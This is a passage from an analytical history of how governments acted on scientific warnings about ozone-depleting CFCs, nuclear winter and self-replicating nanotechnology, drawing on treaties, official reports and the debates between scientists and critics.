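The description is fair but doesn't explain the timing, because the campaign was loudest in 1975, when it was losing. In 1980 EPA proposed to extend controls to the remaining uses, and producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the plan. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that they hardly needed to fight it. The public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone, and the new Reagan administration had little sympathy for more regulation. The academy had also cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. Dialogue Earth attributes the growing uncertainty of those years to scientists discovering how complicated the chemistry was.

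Industry also funded some science that was inconvenient for it. Benedick recalls that when the British government stopped funding the Antarctic team that discovered the ozone hole, American chemical manufacturers paid for its work instead.

The aerosol ban may have contributed to the stall, because it dealt with the use that people cared about and left the others unrestricted. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam soon offset the drop in aerosol use. By 1984, American and world production had passed their pre-ban levels.

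### Vienna, Antarctica, Montreal

Governments had been discussing the problem since the spring of 1977, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) brought 33 countries together in Washington. UNEP set up a group in 1981 to draft a treaty, and in March 1985 twenty nations signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. The convention did not require any country to cut production of ozone-destroying chemicals. A Clinton White House report notes that its value lay in creating a legal framework for a later, binding protocol.

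Two months later, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was dropping sharply every spring. October readings had fallen from 300 to 320 units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. Farman's team suspected CFCs, but no model could produce so large a loss. Molina and others later showed in the laboratory that chlorine compounds react very quickly on icy surfaces like those in Antarctic winter clouds. The 1974 calculations had covered only reactions between gases.

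Formal talks on a protocol opened in December 1986. The European Community led the opposition, and Benedick remembers finding one of its official instructions drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Some American officials also wanted a weaker treaty and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The suggestion was widely ridiculed, and President Reagan then decided in favour of strong controls.

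In September 1987, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They agreed to freeze the production and consumption of the main CFCs and then cut them to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

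The negotiators had built regular reviews by expert panels into the treaty, and governments soon used them to tighten it. In London in June 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund for poorer countries. The United States later brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. By 2018 the protocol had halted 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes the layer as recovering over the coming decades.

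The warning was correct, and Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1995. But they had expected ozone to thin slowly, most strongly at 35 to 40 kilometres, and the worst loss came abruptly, at about 15 to 21 kilometres over Antarctica. Benedick points out that chlorine levels there had tripled with no visible effect on ozone before the collapse began. A government waiting for a gradual decline to confirm the theory would have seen nothing until it was too late to prevent the hole.

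### Did the hole force governments to act?

The discovery of the ozone hole cannot explain the American aerosol ban, which came seven years earlier, or the Vienna Convention. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* gives the popular version, in which the discovery frightened the world into action. That could still be true of the Montreal Protocol, but the accounts conflict.

Benedick told the Senate that during the negotiations most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly that might have had natural causes. The case for controls rested on theory. Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a hole caught the attention of the press and public as a declining trend could not, and call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". A National Academies volume gives a different cause, that CFC emissions had started rising again. In June 1986, DuPont's scientists ran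 standard models with growing production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

Benedick had some reason to remember the treaty as an act of foresight, but his account is compatible with Maxwell and Briscoe's. Diplomats can keep the hole out of their formal arguments even when ministers and voters are preoccupied with it. The hole probably brought the protocol forward or made it stricter, though it is hard to say by how much. Its influence on the London agreement is much clearer. By then, aircraft measurements had tied the hole to chlorine, and a scientific panel had reported in March 1988 that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere.

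### How ready were the substitutes?

In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. In March 1988, within a week of the panel's report, the company said it would stop making them altogether. Many people have concluded that it had replacements ready.

In Grist (2011), Parson called this one of several wrong things that "everyone knows" about ozone. He wrote that any competent chemist could have listed a couple of dozen plausible alternatives in 1974, but that companies developed them only under the threat of regulation. *lost in ozone again* (2011) quotes a reply by the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., who argued that if companies could start in 1986 and have workable substitutes within three years, the problem was "technologically trivial" and offers few lessons for climate change. Benedick also says regulation came first, but he dates the race for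 substitutes to after the signing of the protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, all too toxic or too expensive, and had dropped the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs were available.

Much of this depends on what "ready" means. DuPont knew which molecules to try but had not worked out how to make them in bulk. It expected them to cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so it could not have sold them widely until governments took CFCs off the market. Parson is therefore right that regulation drove the substitutes, but Pielke is also right that the task was manageable. Once industry conceded that it could finish in about five years, a phase-out became much easier to demand.

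A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had mentioned money in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe are unconvinced, and argue that the real choice came in 1986. The aerosol ban, which DuPont had fought in the 1970s, had helped give it a commercial reason to want a global ban. American producers were left with too many factories and thin profits, while European rivals went on selling CFCs for sprays. The substitutes promised higher margins and few competitors. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and a treaty would bind the Europeans too.

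CFC producers did not get everything they wanted. Congress taxed their windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make them without a cleaning step.

### Ten years of meetings

The third explanation, that an international forum already existed, fits the dates best. When attention returned in 1986, governments already had a convention to attach a protocol to and people who had been arguing over the subject for years. Parson credits the institutions with making it harder to delay action by citing spurious scientific disagreement. They also gave Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, the standing to press governments for more. But governments had been meeting since 1977 without agreeing on any mandatory cut, so a forum was not enough by itself.

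UNEP convened those meetings because of Molina and Rowland's prediction. If they had never worked on CFCs, Farman's team would probably still have found the hole in 1985, since the British had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s. But scientists would have had to identify the cause almost from scratch, and diplomats would then have had no convention to build on.

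## Nuclear winter: official attention without a change of policy

In 1977 Congress gave the EPA the power to act against threats to the stratosphere before anyone had proved damage. No agency had comparable authority over nuclear war, which scientists soon realised could disturb the atmosphere far more than the gases from spray cans. In 1982 Paul Crutzen, a chemist who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, and John Birks of the University of Colorado pointed out that a nuclear war would set cities and forests on fire and fill the air with smoke. Earlier studies had dealt mainly with blast, radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject that September.

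Crutzen and Birks did not estimate how cold it would get. Five American scientists did so the following year, and their prediction of a "nuclear winter" became one of the most famous scientific warnings of the Cold War. Nuclear weapons had existed for almost forty years and had destroyed two cities, but nobody had seen them change the climate, so this was still an early warning.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

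*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, traces the effect through a chain of processes that starts with the choice of targets. The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites whatever will burn nearby, and a city full of timber, plastic and oil supplies far more fuel than a missile silo in open farmland. The fires give off smoke containing soot, which absorbs sunlight very well. A firestorm may develop in light winds and on flat ground, with air rushing in from every side and a central column of hot air carrying the smoke upwards.

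The smoke's effects depend largely on how high it rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere but hardly affects it in the stratosphere, above the weather. Sunlight may also heat the soot and lift it higher. Winds then spread it around the hemisphere and across the equator. Because the soot absorbs sunlight, the upper air warms while the ground below grows dark and cold. Crops fail, and people starve even in countries that were not bombed.

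Nobody can test the whole chain, but forest fires, the bombing of Hiroshima and volcanic eruptions provide evidence about parts of it. In 1815 the Indonesian volcano Tambora threw up enough fine dust to cool the world by about one degree Celsius, and the freezes that followed were so severe that 1816 became known as the year without a summer. The warning also concerns only what would follow a nuclear war, so the fact that no such war has happened is not evidence for or against it.

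### The TTAPS study

The idea of nuclear winter came partly from observations of Mars. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the American Sunday magazine *Parade*, Sagan (1983) recalled that the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached Mars in 1971 during a global dust storm. Dust high in the atmosphere had warmed the air and cooled the surface. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, and his colleagues James Pollack and Brian Toon of NASA applied the same physics to volcanoes on Earth, and their results agreed well with the measured cooling. They then joined Richard Turco, a specialist in the effects of nuclear weapons, and Thomas Ackerman to study nuclear war. Their paper is known as TTAPS, from the initials of the five surnames.

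The team modelled several dozen wars. In the baseline case, the two sides set off 10,400 explosions with a combined force of 5,000 megatons, or 5 billion tons of TNT, and aim a fifth of it at cities and industry. Sagan, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, gave enough of the assumptions to reconstruct how much smoke the urban fires produce:

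| | Inner cities | Suburbs |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 12,000 km² | 230,000 km² |
| Material burned per cm² | 10 g | 1.5 g |
| Total burned | 1.2 billion tonnes | 3.45 billion tonnes |
| Share that becomes smoke | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Smoke | 13 million tonnes | 124 million tonnes |

The smoke totals about 137 million tonnes, and Sagan thought that severe effects would begin at around 100 million. But nine-tenths of it comes from the suburbs. If suburban fires turned only 1.1 per cent of their fuel into smoke, as inner-city fires do, the total would drop to about 51 million tonnes, roughly half the threshold. A modest change in one poorly known fraction can therefore determine whether the model predicts a catastrophe, even before considering how high the smoke rises.

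*Nuclear winter*, published in *Science* in December 1983, reported that many wars of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Sagan told *Parade* readers that temperatures in the baseline case would fall to −25°C and stay below freezing for months, even after a summer war. Scouras and colleagues put the baseline minimum at −20°C, reached about a month after the war.

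Most surprisingly, the model predicted that a much smaller war would cause cold and darkness almost as severe as in the baseline. In this war, 1,000 warheads burn the centres of 100 cities with a total of 100 megatons, less than one per cent of the explosive power in the arsenals of the time.

The model was one-dimensional: it tracked smoke and heat up and down through the air but not across the globe. Sagan acknowledged this in *Foreign Affairs*, estimating that winds might reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30 per cent, for example from 40 degrees to 30. He left this correction out of the rest of his argument to allow a margin of safety. He also left out effects that would make things worse, such as the heated upper air becoming so stable that soot stayed up longer. Critics also complained that the model treated rain crudely and omitted climate feedbacks.

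### *Parade* before *Science*

Sagan and his colleagues presented their results to almost 100 scientists at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. The public first heard of the results on 30 October, when *Parade* carried them to more than 10 million Americans. A conference in Washington opened the next day, with Soviet scientists taking part by satellite, and the *Science* paper followed eight weeks later. Opponents could easily object that the results had been publicized before they appeared in a journal, though other scientists had by then examined the work at length.

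Sagan was the best-known scientist in the United States, thanks to his television series *Cosmos*. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* cites the astrobiologist David Grinspoon's view that Sagan contributed little of the science but that his co-authors needed his public standing. Three of them worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration until Sagan won him over.

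The historian William Knoblauch (2014) describes a publicity campaign that included a public relations firm, a tour of college campuses and television films. He also notes that Sagan explained nuclear winter to tens of millions of Americans on the ABC panel discussion that followed *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war. Luck may also have helped. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), one of the people behind the launch said that reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada, where the military had restricted coverage, needed something else to write about.

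### A precise request that no single body could grant

The *Parade* article ended by assuring readers that humanity could still save itself "if we so choose", but did not say who should act. In the far more specific *Foreign Affairs* article, Sagan estimated that roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads would be enough to set off the climatic catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind meant for targets in the other's homeland. He wanted the world to cut its strategic arsenals by more than 90 per cent and thought this could bring them below the threshold by about the year 2000.

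Outsiders could have checked whether governments were meeting this request, unlike Bill Joy's. But no institution could grant it on its own. The president could propose cuts in American weapons, but even if the United States had scrapped all its warheads, the Soviet arsenal would have remained several times over the threshold. As the superpowers approached the threshold, Britain, France and China would have had to limit their forces too. Sagan found two existing treaties that might help, a 1977 convention against environmental warfare and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members had promised to negotiate towards disarmament. He did not expect either to be decisive.

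He also considered smaller steps and disliked most of them. A treaty against targeting cities would be almost impossible to verify, since a missile crew could restore the old coordinates within an hour of an inspection. Small, accurate warheads that burrowed into the ground before exploding would start fewer fires, but they would also be ideal for a surprise attack. Shelters would have to keep whole families alive for months and would do nothing for people in other countries.

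A single government could still take some smaller measures on its own. Scouras and colleagues mention food stocks, seed banks and changes to its target lists. In September 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* quoted a spokesman for the federal civil defence agency, who admitted that it "has not gone into the long-range implications". The agency could have begun planning for a failed harvest without Soviet consent, but Sagan's campaign focused on nuclear arsenals.

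### Hearings, research and two reports

The US government examined the warning. In 1983, an internal study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, similarly found that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive text that Portside (2024) reprinted. In December 1984, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory. Sagan and his critics testified to Congress several times in 1984 and 1985, and the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation paid for research.

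In 1985 Congress also required the secretary of defense to review the science and its implications for policy. In its report that March, the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear winter was possible but concluded that this would "only strengthen the basic imperative" of American policy, which was to prevent nuclear war. It rejected the idea that the United States could relax its guard because fear of the climatic effects would restrain the Soviet Union. It argued that nobody could know what Soviet leaders believed or how they would behave in a crisis. Congress asked for a second report in 1986. It also passed a law requiring the administration to discuss joint research with the Soviet Union.

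*Nuclear Winter*, a 1986 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the theory plausible but found major uncertainties in the war scenarios, the research on fires and the climate models. The administration had set up a research programme across several agencies, with a funding increase of $2 million for fiscal year 1986. Some scientists thought this was too little. GAO described the administration as cautious about changing defence policy because of the theory, and found that most people who saw a need for change were outside government.

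The UN commissioned its own study and accepted it without dissent in 1988, according to The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter*. These responses put the warning at step two of the outcome scale, because Congress used binding law only to order reports and talks about research, and no government had to change how it built, stored or aimed its weapons.

### One finding, several policies

President Reagan cited nuclear winter to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against missiles. The argument had some appeal because each warhead stopped would mean one fewer burning city. Sagan used the same finding to argue against the plan. He pointed out that even optimists expected 5 to 30 per cent of attacking missiles to get through. With 18,000 warheads, even the lowest estimate would let through 900, which was within the range he considered catastrophic. He also expected an adversary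 to respond to a shield by building more missiles.

The Soviet government declared the theory of nuclear winter proved and cited it against the American idea that a nuclear war could stay limited, but gave no public sign of changing its own plans. Leon Gouré, an American political scientist, testified in 1984 that the only lesson Soviet sources drew was that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. In a December 1984 assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, since declassified and posted by The Black Vault, American intelligence analysts wrote that they knew Soviet leaders' public statements but not their private views.

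Scouras and colleagues found that experts' opinions on nuclear winter closely track their opinions on nuclear weapons. Sagan fits this pattern, since he had opposed the arms race before he had a climate model to cite. The pattern doesn't show that any of them was wrong about the smoke, but it helps explain why so few people changed their minds.

### Nuclear autumn

During the 1980s, climate modellers moved from one-dimensional to three-dimensional models, which could account for how winds and oceans would moderate the cold. The predicted cooling was often milder. In December 1986 CBS reported that some scientists now expected a severe but survivable "nuclear fall", which became better known as nuclear autumn. One of them, Starley Thompson, said that nothing in his simulations made him think human extinction was a real possibility. Michael MacCracken, who also worked on global models, told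 the documentary producer Retro Report that his group had found a climatic effect but nothing like Sagan's.

The name "nuclear autumn" makes the revised forecast seem milder than it was. Agricultural scientists whom Sagan consulted said that a drop of 12 to 15 degrees would wipe out American wheat and corn, and improved models in the early 1990s still predicted that land would cool by 10 to 20 degrees on average. The revision undermined the claim that humanity might die out, but mass starvation remained a threat. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, thinks that much of the public nevertheless concluded that the danger had been exaggerated and stopped worrying.

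Political opponents encouraged that conclusion. Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb and now supported missile defence, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He argued that nobody knew enough to be sure the climate would cool, though he did not deny that it might. *Reason* magazine treated the prediction as the latest in a series of false scares meant to justify more government. In 1984 supporters of missile defence founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to balance criticism of the plan with favourable views. *Smithsonian* magazine reports that the institute later used the same tactics against climate science.

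Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the critics had interests of their own, because the weapons laboratories stood to gain from the military build-up that Sagan opposed. Scouras and colleagues, who are sceptical of both sides, attribute part of the problem to Sagan's decision to mix science and policy from his first article onwards.

### Did it influence Gorbachev or Reagan?

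Historians disagree about how much the warning achieved. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the most detailed history of nuclear winter, concluded that the theory was plausible but had little effect on policy. In a 2014 article that Knoblauch reviewed, Paul Rubinson argued that the theory gave scientists on both sides of the Cold War a way to challenge their governments' version of the truth. The effect was stronger in the Soviet Union, where Vladimir Brodsky and an independent peace group, the Moscow Trust Group, publicised nuclear winter as a danger to both sides. The authorities tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism". Rubinson found that Congress largely ignored the theory, while some Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, listened.

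Several remarks suggest that the warning about nuclear winter reached both Reagan and Gorbachev. In February 1985 Reagan said that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war would "wipe out the Earth as we know it", and mentioned nuclear winter by name. Von Hippel recalls Gorbachev saying that nuclear winter had increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. According to a Sagan biographer cited by *Smithsonian* magazine, Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation.

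These remarks are weak evidence of a change in policy. Reagan was building up American forces when he made his. Gorbachev had a failing economy and would have wanted to spend less on weapons regardless of the climate predictions. The treaty they signed in December 1987 abolished one class of missile but adopted nothing like Sagan's threshold. World stockpiles have since fallen to about a quarter of their 1980s level, but a quarter of the nearly 50,000 warheads Sagan counted is still far more than 2,000.

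Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that the nuclear winter warning had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s, and they call it speculative to credit the warning with ending the Cold War. This does not contradict Rubinson's finding, because he wrote mostly about protest and debate, where the warning clearly had an effect, while they looked for a change in policy. Gorbachev may well have taken the warning seriously as one more reason to do what he already wanted to do. The case that it influenced Soviet policy would be considerably stronger if minutes showed that officials weighed it before making a particular concession, but neither Knoblauch nor the Johns Hopkins review cites any such minutes.

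### Why interest faded

Scouras and colleagues consider four explanations for the loss of government interest in nuclear winter and give most weight to the end of the Cold War. Once a large nuclear war seemed unlikely, its climatic effects seemed less urgent, and research money went elsewhere. They admit that this explanation has weakened over time, because fear of nuclear war has returned without a comparable revival of official interest.

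Another difficulty is that their own count of publications peaked soon after 1983 and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, before the Berlin Wall came down. The end of the Cold War may have stopped only the little research that remained.

The three other explanations fit the earlier decline better. Nobody agreed on what to do about nuclear winter, and officials could easily dismiss the only complete remedy, near-total disarmament, as impractical. The science remained uncertain, which suited people who disliked its implications. The subject had also been political from the start, so officials could attribute unwelcome results to the scientists' politics.

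Nuclear deterrence also gave officials a reason to keep quiet. If a government publicised nuclear winter, its enemies might conclude that it would never use its weapons because doing so would be suicidal. But some strategists argued that nuclear winter strengthens deterrence by making war even more terrible. An official who accepted either argument would have had little reason to press for smaller arsenals.

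### New studies, old disagreements

Research revived in 2007, when Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock, with colleagues, modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They estimated that it would cool the world by an average of 1.25°C for years and cut rain and snowfall by 10 per cent. With the larger amounts of smoke expected from a war between the United States and Russia, they found cooling of 7 to 8°C. These results came from much better climate models and supported the earlier concern, though the estimates of fires and smoke used in them were still rough.

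In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged those inputs. They used the same India–Pakistan scenario and climate model as an earlier study by Michael Mills and colleagues, which had predicted cooling of up to 1.6°C. But they simulated the fires in detail and found that much less soot reached high altitudes. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulated fire was not typical of the mass fires that bombing would start in crowded cities. The two groups disagreed mainly about how much fuel the cities contained and whether a firestorm would form.

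Livermore then ran its own study, published in 2020, which found a larger effect on the climate than Los Alamos had, but one that faded sooner than Mills and colleagues predicted. Ross argues that university and civilian scientists have historically predicted severe effects, while weapons laboratories have played them down. The pattern is real, but Livermore fits it poorly, because its staff produced one of the more alarming estimates in 1983 and an intermediate one in 2020.

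Congress returned to the subject in 2021, when it ordered a study from the National Academies. The study appeared in June 2025. According to Ross, the committee found wide agreement that the world would cool substantially if a large amount of soot reached the upper atmosphere. Studies conflicted on whether that much soot would get there, and the committee mostly declined to say which were more credible. After four decades, the central uncertainty is still about fires and smoke. The committee recommended sustained research.

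The UN General Assembly set up a panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, says in *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* that the panel has 21 members, covers climate, health, farming and the world economy, and is due to report in 2027. It includes a scientist from a weapons laboratory, Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Its members have also been considering effects other than temperature. At a June 2026 meeting, described in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), speakers discussed how a war could break supply chains and damage fisheries that might otherwise replace lost crops.

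The panel is another official inquiry, at step two of the scale, and has no power over any country's arsenal. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries, including China, voted to create it. Britain, France and Russia, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against it.

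## Nanotechnology: the feared machines were set aside and small particles were regulated

In 1986, the American engineer Eric Drexler published a book arguing that engineers would one day build machines that could construct things molecule by molecule, and that these machines could end scarcity or destroy life on Earth. The book made the word "nanotechnology" famous, and Bill Joy took up its warnings in *Wired* in April 2000. When governments later regulated nanotechnology, they used the word to mean very small particles in sunscreen, food and factory air. They never made rules for the machines that Drexler and Joy described.

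### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler distinguished bulk technology, which handles atoms by the trillion to make anything from flint axes to silicon chips, from molecular technology, which would put individual molecules where an engineer wanted them. He thought living cells already proved this was possible. A ribosome strings amino acids together into a protein in the order specified by a strand of RNA, and some proteins do mechanical work, such as pulling on muscle fibres or turning the propeller that drives a bacterium through water. Drexler expected engineers to learn to design proteins, build tiny robot arms out of them, and use the arms to handle other molecules.

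Drexler called the machine at the end of this path an assembler. It would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bonded at a chosen spot. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, points out that he never claimed an assembler could make everything. But he did think it could make another assembler, and both the promise and the danger depend on this. A single assembler works on too small a scale to produce anything visible, but a machine that copies itself doubles its numbers with every round. Drexler imagined a copying time of 1,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings in ten hours and turns one machine into more than 68 billion. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, though he added that they would run out of raw material long before then.

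Drexler worried about a replicator that could live on whatever it found outdoors, unlike one that needs a vat of special chemicals and stops when the vat is empty. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes his description of tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this the grey goo problem. The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but the name was a reminder that something able to wipe out all life might still be less interesting than a weed.

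Drexler warned about nanotechnology but did not ask anyone to stop developing it. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, explains that he considered the technology inevitable and urged society to prepare for it. He co-founded the Foresight Institute for this purpose and proposed defensive machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. He also argued that the danger of abuse made it imperative for the United States and its allies to pursue research vigorously. A minister who accepted his warning would therefore have had a reason to spend more on nanotechnology.

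### Joy's case for giving up the research

Joy, the chief scientist and a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and enjoyed it, but physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and was dismayed at how much of its section on dangers he had forgotten. He now thought the breakthrough leading to assemblers was likely within 20 years.

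In his essay, Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetics and robotics (he feared that intelligent robots might also copy themselves) and compared all three with the weapons of the twentieth century. A state needed rare materials, closely guarded information and large facilities to build a nuclear bomb. The new technologies would need only knowledge, which people can copy freely, so a small group or even one person could do enormous harm. Self-replication would multiply that harm because, as Joy put it, "A bomb is blown up only once", but one robot can become many. An accident would be as dangerous as an attack, since a single escape might be enough to cause the same harm.

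Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them. Drexler's immune system might malfunction and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect, and Joy did not believe that anyone could build shields against the other two technologies in time. That left only relinquishment, his word for giving up the most dangerous research.

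The argument about self-replication is the best part of Joy's essay, but it covers three fields that were at different stages. Genetic engineers had worked since the 1970s with organisms that copy themselves, and the NIH had rules for that work, but nobody had a nanotechnological replicator or a plan for building one. Joy prescribed the same remedy for both fields and never specified which experiments should stop.

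### Who could have carried it out?

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which treaties on biological and chemical weapons later reinforced. A president could order that because the weapons programme belonged to the government. But Joy wrote that companies were doing almost all the development of the new technologies, for profit, and that the same laboratory work could serve both commercial and military ends. Enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and in laboratories, and scientists willing to report their colleagues, but no institution had the power to order any of this.

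Near the end of the essay, Joy described his one request to a named body. He had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up these issues as an extension of its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. The academy could convene meetings but had no power to stop experiments. Joy also wrote that his "immediate hope" was to take part in a much larger discussion, and by that standard the essay succeeded.

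For nanotechnology alone, federal research funding offered a more promising means of control. In February 2000, two months before Joy's essay appeared, the Clinton administration sent Congress its plan for a National Nanotechnology Initiative, which would coordinate research across federal agencies, and asked it to double the funding. Those agencies could have attached a condition to their grants, as the NIH had done in 1976. They could have taken it from the Foresight Institute's guidelines, which already asked researchers not to build artificial replicators able to reproduce in a natural environment. Joy was unusually well placed to suggest such a condition, because he had co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology, according to the supercomputing director Sid Karin. But he did not ask the funding agencies for anything in the essay.

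A grant condition would not have bound companies or foreign laboratories. It would also have forbidden something no grant-holder was trying to do, but it would therefore have hindered almost no research, and officials would have had a rule in place if anyone ever came close to doing it.

### The replies

The essay attracted a lot of attention for a long magazine article about hypothetical machines. Karin, writing that July, mentioned a CNN interview and several forums sponsored by the Aspen Institute. He disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but called the discussion invaluable and urged other scientists to join in.

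The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who thought the technology impossible, but he thought Joy's remedy was too broad. Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology couldn't be cancelled like a single project because it grows out of a trend towards smaller parts in nearly every industry. He believed a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, and endorsed the Foresight Institute's rule. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a replicator stores no copy of its own instructions and has to receive them from a central computer, so that stopping the broadcast would stop the copying.

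This is the most useful reply, because it turns an impossible request into one that an agency could have adopted. Kurzweil is less convincing when he takes comfort from his belief that people had kept computer viruses under control with a kind of immune system. That system lets many viruses through and repairs the damage afterwards. He replied that people would try much harder against a lethal replicator, which is surely true, but they might have only one attempt.

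Max More, a philosopher, opposed relinquishment on different grounds in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought worldwide agreement had practically no chance. If only some countries stopped, he argued, it would be the cautious ones, and the others would have the most powerful technology in the world to themselves. More also thought that Joy had left out most of the harm relinquishment would do. Billions of people suffer from diseases that these technologies might cure, and he counted the deaths caused by delay as part of that harm.

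More's argument about disarmament depends on whether having the technology helps a country defend itself. Joy had said that it mostly would not. History partly supports both. The United States concluded that it was safer without biological weapons, because others could cheaply copy any it developed. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them and then secretly expanded its programme, as More would have predicted.

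John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were easy. Computer simulations at Xerox's research centre, where Drexler and Merkle had worked with Brown and Duguid, had convinced them that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody had laid out a detailed route from a simulation to a working device. They also thought Joy had ignored society's ability to respond. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but by 2000 consumer boycotts and protests were forcing companies to retreat.

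The example of the crops is weaker than it looks, because the protests began after the seeds were on sale. With grey goo, a response after the first escape would be too late. Brown and Duguid (2001) gave a better argument in *Don't Count Society Out*. They pointed out that replication always depends on an environment, and that the first artificial replicators would be feeble and work only in carefully controlled conditions. People would therefore have a long time to control the machines by controlling what the machines needed. This is a strong argument against an accidental catastrophe, but not against somebody deliberately making a hardier version. Their general confidence also deserves some doubt, because in the same essay they judged computer science almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, and such machines existed within about two decades.

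Joy later proposed something closer to ordinary policy. In a TED talk excerpted in Peterson's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, he said that more technology could not solve the problem and that governments needed better policies, including ones that used markets. This was easier to imagine than relinquishment, but he still named no agency.

### What the Initiative called nanotechnology

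Drexler had used "nanotechnology" to mean building with molecular machines, but the Initiative defined it mainly by size. At a 2005 workshop, recorded in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), Barbara Karn of the EPA explained that it covered materials with at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), whose properties change because they are so small. She said it also covered the ability to build new structures from clusters of atoms and molecules. Under this definition, stain-resistant coatings and computer chips with fine enough wiring count as nanotechnology, so a large nanotechnology programme need not mention assemblers at all.

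There were innocent reasons for defining the field this way. Agencies were already funding chemistry, materials science and electronics at this scale, and a common label let them coordinate the work and present it to Congress as a single programme. But the promoters still used some of Drexler's vision after they dropped his machines. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, observes that big science needs a vision to capture the public's imagination, and quotes the title of the government's 1999 brochure, *Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. Karn told the workshop that the ultimate goal was to assemble essentially anything from scratch. The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, argued that politicians thought they were funding Drexler's vision, while the industry's lobbyist, Mark Modzelewski, dismissed it as "fantasies".

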